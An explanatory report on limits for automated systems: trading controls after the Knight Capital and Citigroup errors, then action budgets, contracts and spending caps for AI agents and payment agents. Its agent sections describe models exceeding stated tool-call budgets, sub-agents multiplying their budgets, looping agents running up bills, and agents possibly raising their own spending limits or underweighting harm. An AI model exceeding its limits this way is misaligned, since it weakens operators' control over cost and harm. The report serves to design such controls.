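Suppose that a faulty program, not a worker, issues the 400 refunds in the opening example, with the ten-minute hold on every refund after the third. The first three go through at once, for $120. The fourth comes 27 seconds after the start and is held for ten minutes. If nobody is watching, the program carries on, and the shop loses the same $16,000 ten minutes later.

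If the fourth refund also alerts a supervisor, who cancels the held payments and stops the program within ten minutes, the shop loses only $120. This works only if the alert reaches somebody who will act on it, and one trading firm's staff ignored dozens of automated alerts before a disastrous morning in 2012. A safer design would cancel held refunds unless the supervisor approves them, as India proposes for its trusted person, but honest customers would then have to wait whenever the supervisor was unavailable.

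## Limits on automated trading

Trading firms have long let software buy and sell shares, often without a person approving each order. The software has permission to trade, and its large losses usually come from bugs or typing mistakes, so there is no bad intent to detect. Limits on automated trading mostly cap the damage, and regulators have described in unusual detail what happened when those limits failed.

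### Knight Capital

In 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, ignored dozens of automated messages. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a faulty software update cost the firm more than $460 million.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller child orders for the exchanges. If a customer wanted 10,000 shares, the router might send 100 child orders for 100 shares each. It had to count the shares bought so that it would stop at 10,000.

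Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

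On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares, or almost 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each child order would probably have caught nothing.

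Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. While the router was still trading, staff trying to find the fault removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had missed an early warning. Between about 8:01 and the 9:30 market open, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

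### A $2 million limit that blocked nothing

Knight's unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at that limit could have stopped the router almost at once.

Instead, Knight relied on people watching a monitoring program. The program displayed positions but not their limits, so staff had to know each limit. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account, but it held trades from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

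Knight had automatic controls elsewhere. For some strategies, one trading group's software shut down when it passed a profit-and-loss limit. Other controls checked for mistaken orders before they reached the router, but none compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight also restricted the price of orders, but not for the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

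Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which had already applied to Knight for a year.

### Checks before an order leaves

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. A broker must have controls to block orders that would take a customer over a credit threshold or the firm over a capital threshold. The controls must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong, individually or over a short period, and apparent duplicates.

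A threshold of this kind should count orders that are still waiting as well as completed trades. The firm blocks a new order if

*E* + *O* + *a* > *L*

where *E* is the exposure from completed trades, *O* the value of orders already sent but not yet completed, *a* the value of the new order and *L* the limit. Suppose the limit is $10 million and the firm has $6 million in completed trades and $3 million in waiting orders. A further order for $2 million would then fail the check. This works like reserving money under a spending cap. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these left out *O*.

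Article 15 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, gives a more detailed list of required controls.

| Control | What it restricts | Example of a mistake it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The price of an order | Offering a €50 share for €5 |
| Maximum order value | The money in one order | Buying €50 million of shares instead of €50,000 |
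| Maximum order volume | The number of shares or units in one order | Typing an amount of money in the quantity field |
| Message limit | The number of new orders, changes and cancellations | A loop that keeps changing the same order |
| Execution throttle | The number of times a strategy repeats | A program that keeps buying because it does not register its earlier purchases |

The execution throttle disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions. A designated staff member must then turn the system back on, whereas an ordinary rate limit resets by itself.

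At Knight, each of the 212 parent orders led to nearly 19,000 trades on average. If the trades had come at an even pace, a throttle that disabled the router as soon as any parent order reached 1,000 trades would have stopped it in less than two and a half minutes instead of 45.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, describes a still better check for Knight's fault. ESMA expects firms to add up the child orders and check that the total does not exceed the parent order. This is more precise than most limits in this report because the parent order gives the number of shares the customer wants, so the firm doesn't have to guess what a normal number would be.

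ESMA and national regulators reviewed these controls in 2024. They found that most firms had built them into their trading, but that firms set and managed them in different ways, and not always robustly.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of units. The trader typed 58 million in the units field, and each unit was worth more than $7,600. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) puts the resulting basket at $444 billion.

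The trader checked the total, but the field showing it depended on an unavailable data feed. The program used a price of −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million, so they carried on.

A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 came from hard limits. The trader dismissed all the others with one click. A final confirmation box showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

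The table shows the main controls the basket met.

| Control | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on each stock | $2 billion or 200 million shares | Stopped 58 of 349 orders, worth $248 billion |
| Soft limit on the whole basket | $100 million | The trader overrode it |
| Soft limits on each stock | $50 million, or 30% of the stock's average daily trading volume | The trader overrode them |
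| Alerts to monitoring staff about large orders | $25 million per order | 284 alerts, which the staff did not escalate |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Several, including a 15% price move | Suspended 242 orders, worth $163 billion |

Citigroup's trading system rejected another seven orders, and an algorithm began to sell the rest in small pieces over the day. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries, at a loss of $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain had briefly fallen by just over 4 percent. The two British regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

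The algorithm's slow pace probably prevented a much larger loss, because most of the basket was still unsold when the trader cancelled. Nothing in the notices suggests that Citigroup had chosen the algorithm as a safety measure.

### Hard limits and alerts

Citigroup's hard limits and automatic suspensions worked without anyone's attention, while its warnings stopped nothing. One badly designed system doesn't prove that warnings are useless. Citigroup's pop-up mixed warnings that needed a decision with notices of orders the system had already blocked. After an earlier incident, in November 2020, a trader had said that the pop-up appeared frequently. People get used to clicking through such warnings, as they do with browser warnings about website certificates.

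The alerts to other staff failed for different reasons. The desk that normally monitored these trades had handed monitoring to another desk eight minutes before the order, because of planned leave. As the market fell, the replacement staff phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why it was falling. A second team's software had filtered out nearly all the alerts. That team emailed the replacement desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, then followed up four hours later.

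ESMA recommends making soft limits harder to dismiss, for example by requiring the trader to re-enter the order details. That might have exposed the mistake at Citigroup, since the trader would have had to look at the two fields again. ESMA also says repeated soft warnings should alert monitoring staff.

Citigroup's hard limits were far too loose. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, below the limit of $2 billion per stock. Limits per stock add up across a basket, just as limits per account add up when someone splits activity among accounts. With 349 stocks, the $2 billion limit would have allowed a basket of up to $698 billion. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days later, but even that would allow $87 billion across the same number of stocks.

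A limit on the whole basket solves this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the error. London adopted it 11 days after the error. The FCA also says that a hard limit on the basket reduces the risk of somebody deliberately abusing the system.

But $4 billion is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A hard limit has to leave room for the largest genuine trades, so a mistaken order for $3 billion would pass. Soft limits are useful for orders like this, which can be unusual for one trader without being too large for the firm. Citigroup's soft limit on the basket did trigger, but without market prices the program could not show the total. The pop-up showed only a line near the bottom of its list stating that the value could not be found, whereas a safer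 program would block any order it could not value.

Enforcement cases cannot show how often limits work, because an order that a limit stops quietly rarely leads to a fine.

### Why trading limits are workable

Trading firms can measure very different orders in one unit, money. This is harder to do for the actions of an AI agent that also sends emails and deletes files. A firm still has to decide how to add up its positions. Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales totaled $6.65 billion, but the difference between them was $350 million. A limit on the difference would have missed most of the exposure, because Knight had bought shares in some companies and shorted shares in others.

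Every order also has to leave the firm before it reaches an exchange, so the firm can check all orders at that point, but the check has to cover every route. Citigroup had a hard limit of 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume, but only for orders that bypassed its trading algorithms. According to the FCA, the same limit on orders sent through the algorithms would have blocked the whole basket.

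A check can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup's staff turned off a control that duplicated another one, and a bug disabled three more, including the check for repeated orders. That May, the firm's router sent about 600 orders a second for a single stock, more than a million in all. The check that would have alerted monitoring staff was disabled, and the exchange noticed the problem instead.

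Firms have good data on what is normal, such as how many of a company's shares change hands in a day. They can use this data to set limits before a program starts trading, as the European Commission requires. But normal conditions change. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, Citigroup raised the price move needed to suspend an order from 5 percent to 15 percent. Nobody reviewed the new figure until after the error in May 2022. A limit of 5 percent would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

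Someone must also be responsible for each limit. Under the EU rules, a firm may release a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have checked it and a designated person has approved it. A trader who can raise the limit can avoid this process. In one Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases, without knowing that they needed permission. Staff responsible for stopping a program also need instructions. Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

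### When stopping does harm

Many trades have two parts that offset each other. Suppose a firm has promised a client the gains on $50 million of shares and is buying the same shares to cover the promise. If a limit halts the purchases at $20 million, the firm has $30 million uncovered, and a 2 percent rise in the market costs it $600,000. The completed trade would have carried very little risk, so the limit has left the firm more exposed.

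The Prudential Regulation Authority describes a similar case at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted to move a holding from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase and split it in two. The first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time, but the second part and the sale did not. The one-sided purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

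The limit applied equally to both halves, so the loss also depended on what the staff did next. Their monitoring program did not show that the two orders belonged together. Citigroup later changed its trading system to check each order's size against the exchange's limits before sending the order.

EU rules require firms to have a "kill" function that immediately cancels any or all of their unfilled orders. Because this function cannot undo completed trades, firms must also be able to shut down a program without disrupting the market, and have another way to manage the positions it leaves behind.

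None of this is a good reason to let a faulty program continue. After a halt, the firm's loss depends on its existing position and how prices move, whereas a program like Knight's enlarges the position every second. Firms can reduce the harm from a halt by checking both halves of a trade before sending either, or by allowing the halted program's operators to send orders that shrink its position. The operators need to know the position to do this, and on the morning of 1 August 2012 Knight's monitoring program was running late and giving inaccurate figures.

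## Action budgets for AI agents

An AI agent may search the web, edit a file and email a customer within a minute. Unlike a trading firm's orders, these actions have no common unit, so operators give agents an action budget, which is a fixed allowance of steps, tool calls, tokens, time or money for a task. Operators often combine several of these limits.

### What to count

| What the budget counts | Failure it bounds | What can still go wrong |
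|---|---|---|
| Steps (rounds in which the model reads and replies) | Going round in circles | One step can be very large |
| Tool calls | Endless searching or retrying | One call can delete a database |
| Tokens | Rambling, or rereading huge files | A harmful command can be very short |
| Time | A forgotten run | A program can do a lot in a minute |
| Computing cost | A surprise bill | Harmful actions can be cheap |
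| Records changed | Mass edits and deletions | One record may matter more than the rest |
| Messages sent | Spam | One message can reveal a secret |

These units are poor substitutes for each other. In *FrontierPhysics*, a 2026 benchmark of physics research tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna, both at their "max" setting, made almost the same number of tool calls in the median run (111 and 103), but Astra's median cost was $15.24 and Luna's was $0.42.

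Long runs also cost more per step, because the software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 5 million tokens in 100 steps and 20 million in 200. Providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, which reduces the increase but doesn't eliminate it.

Many operators still use a step limit to control spending. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this with a cap of about half a cent, and spending under step limits exceeded the cap by up to 1,395 percent.

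### Four places for a limit

Anthropic describes an agent as a loop in which the model reads the prompt, calls a tool, receives the result, and repeats until it has finished the task. An operator can limit this loop in four places.

| Place | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Tell the model it has 50 tool calls | The model may miscount or carry on |
| The software running the agent | Stop after 50 calls or $5 | Misses whatever runs outside that software |
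| The tool | Let the mail tool send 20 messages a day | Each tool counts only its own actions |
| The provider's account | Cap the month's spending on models | Stops every agent on the account, and ignores what the tools do |

Limits in the running software are easy to add but may be off by default. Docker's *Budget* lets an operator cap the money, tokens or working time of a run, across all its agents or for particular ones. A run has no budget unless the operator sets one.

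The tool is the best place to count records and messages. An agent can delete 10,000 database rows with one command, which the software running the agent counts as one call. The database can count the rows, whichever agent or program sent the command.

### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) presents the most developed scheme for combining these limits. It defines a contract as seven parts, *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ). The last column of the table applies these parts to an AI agent at the refund desk.

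| Part | Meaning | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | The input the agent accepts | An order number and a complaint |
| *O* | The output required, with a minimum quality | A decision with a written reason |
| *S* | The skills and tools it may use | Looking up orders and issuing refunds |
| *R* | Limits on resources | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds and $5 |
| *T* | A start time and a maximum duration | Ten minutes from the first message |
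| Φ (phi) | Weighted conditions for success | Right customer, right amount |
| Ψ (psi) | Conditions that end the contract | Any limit reached, time over, or a person cancels |

The agent succeeds if the weights of the conditions it meets add up to a set threshold. But it must stay within every resource limit, and unused time does not increase its token limit.

Budgets fail most easily when agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, as they often do. Suppose an agent limited to 100 tool calls starts five sub-agents and gives each the same limit. Together the sub-agents can make 500 calls. If each starts five more with that limit, the new ones can make 2,500. This is splitting among identities again, except that a new identity takes almost no effort to create.

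Ye and Tan's rule is that for every resource, the sub-agents' budgets *b*₁, *b*₂, ... must not sum to more than the parent's budget *B*:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + ... + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

The five sub-agents can then have 20 calls each. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent of the budget for coordination and surprises. Reserving ten of the 100 calls leaves 18 for each sub-agent. When a sub-agent finishes early, its unused calls return to a shared pool.

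A shared counter can cap total use without dividing the budget. Anthropic lets the limits of a customer's workspaces add up to more than the organization's limit, because the organization's limit still applies. Five sub-agents could likewise have limits of 100 calls each if a shared counter stops them all when their combined calls reach 100. This leaves less of the budget unused than dividing it, but one busy sub-agent can leave nothing for the others.

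### Four experiments

Ye and Tan tested their contracts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, small models from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

| Experiment | Tasks | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 70 programming problems | 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds, against no token limit and 6 rounds | 90% fewer tokens; 52.9% solved, against 60.0% |
| Research | 50 topics, three agents on each | Separate budgets and limits per tool, against none | Sub-budgets never exceeded the parent's; one agent overspent |
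| Logic | 50 puzzles | 30, 60 or 90 seconds, with more reasoning allowed each time | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
| Crisis messages | 24 scenarios | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds, against no contract | 23% fewer tokens; no significant difference in quality |

In the code experiment, one agent wrote a program and another tested it, then approved it or asked for changes. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The token limit cannot have caused this drop, because no run reached it. A single run that reached 50,000 tokens would have made the variance at least three times what Ye and Tan report.

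The saving must have come from the lower limit on rounds and from the prompts, which showed the contracted agents their remaining budget. Model calls per problem only halved, from 9 to 4.5, while tokens per call fell from about 3,850 to 770, so the agents apparently wrote much less each time. The two groups differed in both rounds and prompts, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The contracted agents solved 37 of the 70 problems, and the others solved 42. That difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but a sample this small could easily miss a real loss of quality. The contracts still seem worthwhile for work that is easy to check, because they reduced token use from 57,700 to about 6,500 per solved problem, and an operator could use some of the saved tokens to retry failures. Where a failure has serious consequences, the five additional failures could matter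 more than the saved tokens.

The research experiment is weaker evidence than its "zero violations" suggests. The software capped total allocations at the parent's 100,000 tokens, which takes only simple arithmetic. Spending is harder to control. One agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If the other agents had used the other 60,000 tokens in the parent's budget, the total would have reached 116,000.

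Quality also varied 26.7 times less under contract in that experiment, but most of that difference comes from one disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run, the ratio falls to 1.4.

Tighter limits clearly reduced accuracy on the logic puzzles. About a quarter of the runs in the fastest mode timed out, compared with a tenth in the slowest. In the crisis experiment, one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything, while the same agent with a contract finished.

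### Telling the model its budget

A soft limit is a budget that the model is told about and expected to track itself. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a version in which Claude receives a running countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Claude may exceed the budget to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt than to complete, and as the budget runs low it can summarize its findings and stop in an orderly way.

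The allowance covers the work that follows one message from the user. Each new message starts a new allowance, so a program that automatically replies "Continue" keeps renewing it.

Token budgets can also differ in which tokens they count. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a prompt that counts only the agent's own reasoning and code. Anthropic's countdown also counts tool outputs, so an agent that reads long documents would use up a budget of the same size much sooner.

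Models without special training follow stated budgets poorly. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave models a tool-call budget. Most made fewer calls when calls cost more, but they still systematically exceeded the limit. None regulated their use when the prompt only implied the cost. *BudgetThinker* (2025) found similar trouble with token limits on mathematics problems. Training a model with regular markers of its remaining budget helped a lot, whereas an earlier training method made the model stop too soon and leave much of its budget unused.

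Part of the problem is that models misjudge how much work is left. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models on four kinds of task, then replayed each run and asked the model at every turn how much more it would need. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 pairings of model and task. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

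Models that were better at a task didn't always estimate its remaining cost better. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often on a search task, but its estimated range contained the true remaining cost 23.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have replaced both and may estimate better.

The estimates were still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the software had stopped each run as soon as the model labeled the task impossible, it would have saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A soft limit therefore seems worth having as an early warning, backed by a hard limit.

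### Why a hard limit overshoots

A hard limit doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but it can only act when the software checks it. Most software checks between calls, and often learns the price of a call only afterwards. Suppose up to *k* calls run at once and each can cost up to *m*. If the software lets a call start whenever recorded spending is below the cap *B*, total spending can reach almost

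*B* + *k* × *m*

If 20 sub-agents share a $10 cap and each call can cost up to $2, all 20 can pass the check and start a call when recorded spending is $9.99, bringing the bill to as much as $49.99. With one agent making one call at a time, the most the bill could reach is $11.99.

Khan reproduced this on a small scale. Three sub-agents shared a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23 units. All three checked the budget before any had recorded its spending, and together they spent 69 units. They overspent in all 30 trials, but the trials were nearly identical and amount to little more than one observation. Reserving the maximum cost before each call prevented the overspending, but the software set aside 31 units for each sub-agent, so only one could run.

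Anthropic's session budgets have a small overshoot of this kind. In *Budgets*, an Anthropic guide, Avilla (2026) gave a research agent a 10-cent cap. The agent made 11 tool calls, spent 12 cents and paused before it had written anything. The platform kept the agent's files and conversation, so when Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued and finished at $1.83.

That cap covers the sub-agents' tokens but not what the tools do. If the agent had rented a server, the server would have kept costing money during the pause.

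A spending cap also works only if the software uses the right prices. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests models on 68 conjectures linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős, allowed $300 per attempt. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the software used another model's prices. One attempt disproved a conjecture but cost $405 at Astra's real prices. The benchmark doesn't count that result, because a working cap would have stopped the attempt before it reached the disproof.

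### Alerts and limits at the provider

The provider's account is the last line of defence, and the names of its settings can mislead.

| Setting | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notification; requests continue |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Requests fail, after a possible slight overshoot |
| Anthropic organization or workspace spend limit | Requests fail |
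| Anthropic session budget | The session pauses after the current request |
| Anthropic task budget | Nothing stops; the model has seen the countdown |
| Anthropic `max_tokens` | Cuts off one response; the next can start |

At OpenAI, requests continue after an organization reaches its monthly spend limit unless an administrator has also turned on "Enforce a hard limit." A hard limit on one project does not stop the organization's other projects.

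Older advice on whether project limits are enforced is unreliable. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reports that support staff had confirmed the limits were notifications only. OpenAI's current documentation describes both notification-only and enforced limits.

On Anthropic's platform, a limit on the default workspace may not cover some usage, including Managed Agents sessions, which often run with nobody watching. The organization's limit does cover these sessions.

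A customer who reaches the monthly cap for their tier gets the same type of error as for an ordinary rate limit, but without a time to retry. Software that automatically retries every such error will keep failing until the month ends or the customer gets a higher cap.

### Runaway bills

The best-documented cases of overspending are fairly small. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and 2026 from public reports on GitHub. The largest loss was about $2,150. In another case, a user lost $235 in four days when Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got stuck in a loop while condensing its own conversation. In one report about a different program, a single model call took in up to 2 million tokens, but a limit on steps would have counted it as one step.

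Khan searched for overspending in projects that already had reports of it, so the catalogue can't show how common overspending is. Companies with private systems also have little reason to publish their bills. Fortune (2026) did interview one chief executive, Mr Jenkins, whose agent cost him about $1,000 in a weekend.

A much larger figure circulates widely. Ye and Tan open their paper with a team whose agents looped for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to a Medium post, which the site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent such failures.

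The $47,000 figure also doesn't match the weekly costs that ZenML repeats ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400), which total $25,658. The loop may well have happened, since two agents asking each other for clarification is a common fault, but the $47,000 is an unconfirmed claim by a company with a commercial interest in it.

A hard cap would have limited the damage in all these cases. If a team expects to spend $127 a week, a weekly cap of $500 would stop a loop like GetOnStack's in its second week.

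### Heavy use and bad intent

Budgets are much worse as signs of what an agent, or the person directing it, is trying to do, because honest runs vary too much. In *FrontierPhysics*, GPT-6 Astra's median run made 111 tool calls, but one run in 20 made 585 or more. Cost varied even more, with a median of $15.24 and one run in 20 at $90.77 or above. A limit at twice the median would stop a good deal of honest research, and a limit at 585 calls would let an ordinary task go wrong for a long time before stopping it.

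An agent can also spend its entire budget on a genuine attempt that fails. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and reached the spending limit on the other 66. Someone looking only at the bill could not tell those attempts from an agent stuck in a faulty loop.

Low use doesn't show that an agent is safe, either. An agent can delete the only copy of a customer database with a single permitted call, while one that reads 10,000 product descriptions has probably harmed nobody. Lin and colleagues separate an agent's internal budget, the tokens it uses to think, from its external budget, such as the money and stock it commits. Most of the limits above restrict the internal budget, although agents usually do damage through the external one.

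Skilled work can also be cheap, which makes cost a still weaker guide to intent. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), which tests AI agents on theoretical physics problems, GPT-6 Astra's attempts at a problem about population growth cost 67 cents or less, and its attempts at one about inertial particles cost $8.37 and $10.30. A similar amount of harmful work would presumably also cost a few dollars, and a spending cap low enough to prevent it would also prevent legitimate work like these physics problems.

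### Weighting actions by harm

One reply is to budget for harm directly. The operator gives each kind of action *i* a weight *w*ᵢ that reflects how much damage it could do and how hard it would be to undo. If the agent takes the action *n*ᵢ times, the software requires

*w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + ... ≤ *H*

where *H* is the harm budget. Suppose *H* is 100 points, reading a product description costs 0.001, changing a record that has a backup costs 1, and deleting a record without one costs 200. The agent can read 10,000 descriptions for 10 points and still make 90 changes. It cannot make a single permanent deletion unless a person approves it.

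Weighting each action by the harm it could do is better than counting every call equally, because it puts the tightest limit on the most harmful actions. Ye and Tan's contracts allow this, since each skill can have its own cost and each tool its own limit, but their experiments did not test costs based on harm.

Weights are hard to set because harm depends on circumstances. Deleting a test file is trivial, and reading one medical record may be serious. An agent could also blank out every field of a record, which counts as a one-point change but amounts to a deletion if the backup doesn't work. Weights should therefore reflect an action's effect, such as whether anyone can restore the data, and not just the name of the command. Even good weights miss harm that comes from combining actions, such as emailing a password, because reading the password and sending an email may each be harmless alone.

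The people responsible for the data or service should set the weights, because they know whether a backup exists and whom a mistake would hurt. A model provider rarely knows either. The person who wants the task finished and an agent working for that person both have a reason to set the weights too low. Under Ye and Tan's scheme, an agent can write contracts for its sub-agents. It can safely decide how to divide 100 calls among them, but it should pass on the weights unchanged.

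A business may also set the weights too low when its customers bear the harm. If an agent sends a customer's medical file to the wrong address, the customer suffers most of the damage but had no say in setting the budget. For actions like that, a regulator or a contract with the customer may have to set a minimum weight.

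## Spending caps for AI agents that make payments

An agent that only makes payments is easier to cap than one that also sends emails and deletes files, because every payment has an amount. But users rarely care only about the amount. Suppose a company tells its agent, "Renew our web hosting with Harbour Hosting for another year, by Friday, for no more than $200." A $200 cap enforces the price limit, but the company needs other checks for the supplier, the service and the deadline.

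### From instruction to settlement

The steps below, based on the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), show how an agent might make a purchase by card. Google published AP2 in 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

1. The agent drafts the terms of the purchase, and the user approves them.
2. Harbour sends the agent a signed cart with the final price.
3. The agent asks a credential provider, the company that holds the user's card details, for a payment token for this cart.
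4. The agent gives the token to Harbour, whose processor sends the payment through the card network to the issuer.
5. The issuer approves the payment, and Harbour renews the service.

Some agents pay with digital coins instead. Under a protocol called x402, Harbour's server would answer the agent's request with a price. The agent would get a signature for a payment in USDC, a coin worth one dollar, and an intermediary called a facilitator would submit the payment to a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions. No card issuer can decline such a payment, so the wallet or whoever signs the payment has to enforce the cap.

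| Where the cap is | What it can restrict | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet balance | Everything the agent spends before the next top-up | Who receives the money |
| Card or token | One purchase, or all purchases on that card | Payments the agent makes by other means |
| Signing service | Each payment, the total per period, and the recipients | Whether the goods are the right ones |
| Payment network or issuer | Amounts and payees on its own cards | Usually, what is in the cart |
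| Merchant | The goods and prices in its own orders | What the agent spends elsewhere |

A merchant's check is also worth little when the merchant is the fraudster.

### Limits the agent cannot change

Fireblocks, which holds digital assets for companies, offers an x402 agent with no spending limit of its own. The agent can check that the account holds enough money, but otherwise it pays whatever price the merchant quotes. It never holds the private key that signs payments, so it must get each signature from Fireblocks, which can refuse if the payment breaks the company's rules on amounts, totals or recipients. This seems the right place for a limit, because someone who takes over the agent's computer can rewrite the agent but not the rules at Fireblocks. Fireblocks also advises companies to require two people to approve any change to those rules.

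The account balance is a second limit. If the agent's account holds $200, nobody can take more than $200 before the next top-up. Weekly top-ups make the balance a weekly cap, but as with any fixed window, someone can spend up to twice that amount around each top-up. An automatic top-up would keep refilling an account that a thief is emptying, so somebody should check where the last $200 went before adding more.

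Circle, the company behind USDC, applies a default limit of 100 USDC a month to its agent wallets. That would block the $200 renewal until the owner raised the limit. Owners who set their own global limits must set one per transaction, one per day, one per week and one per month. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm any change, which should stop an agent from raising its own limit unless it can read that email account.

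These limits apply only to requests that go through Circle. A wallet can also approve another party to withdraw money later, as some trading programs require. Circle counts the full amount of each approval towards the limit when the agent requests it, but a new limit does not cancel older approvals. If the agent approved 500 USDC for a trading program that has not yet withdrawn any of it, the program can still withdraw all 500 after the owner sets a limit of 100.

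The card networks are also working on ways to identify agents. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a standard that helps merchants tell Visa-approved agents from hostile bots, but identifying an agent doesn't limit how much it spends.

### Signed mandates

A mandate is a record of what an agent may buy or pay, digitally signed by the user so that anyone can detect a later change. AP2 uses two kinds. The *Checkout Mandate* covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The *Payment Mandate* covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and, if there is one, the card network.

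If the user is present, they approve the finished cart and its price. If not, they sign "open" mandates in advance, with constraints such as a maximum price. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. The merchant and the payment companies then check the closed mandates against the open ones, using ordinary code, not a language model.

Mastercard and Google launched a similar format, Verifiable Intent, in 2026, and it was still a draft (version 0.1) that spring. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) outlines the format. Revka, a third-party program that implements it, lists individual fields, which may differ from the official text in places. The table compares the two formats when the user is absent.

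| Part of the instruction | AP2 | Verifiable Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of one payment | Maximum, optional minimum, currency | Optional maximum and minimum, currency |
| Seller and payee | Lists of allowed merchants and payees | The same |
| Goods | Acceptable product IDs and a quantity | The same; brand, colour and size are for information only |
| Payment method | List of allowed methods | One named method |
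| Total budget | Maximum over repeated payments | Maximum over repeated payments |
| Recurrence | How often, and optionally how many times | The same, plus a start date and optional end date |
| Timing | Optional range of payment dates and optional expiry | The mandate lasts from 24 hours to 30 days |

Neither format is meant to capture everything. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. The number of tickets and the price are easy to check, but "near the main stage" can be checked only if somebody lists the acceptable seats. Otherwise, the agent has to judge. If the request is too vague to fulfil, the merchant can ask the user to come back and confirm.

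The agent also writes the first draft of the mandate. AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants, but the user must approve the draft on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. If the agent misunderstands the request and the user approves the draft without reading it, every later check will enforce the mistake. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2, therefore does not assume that the constraints in a mandate represent what the user meant.

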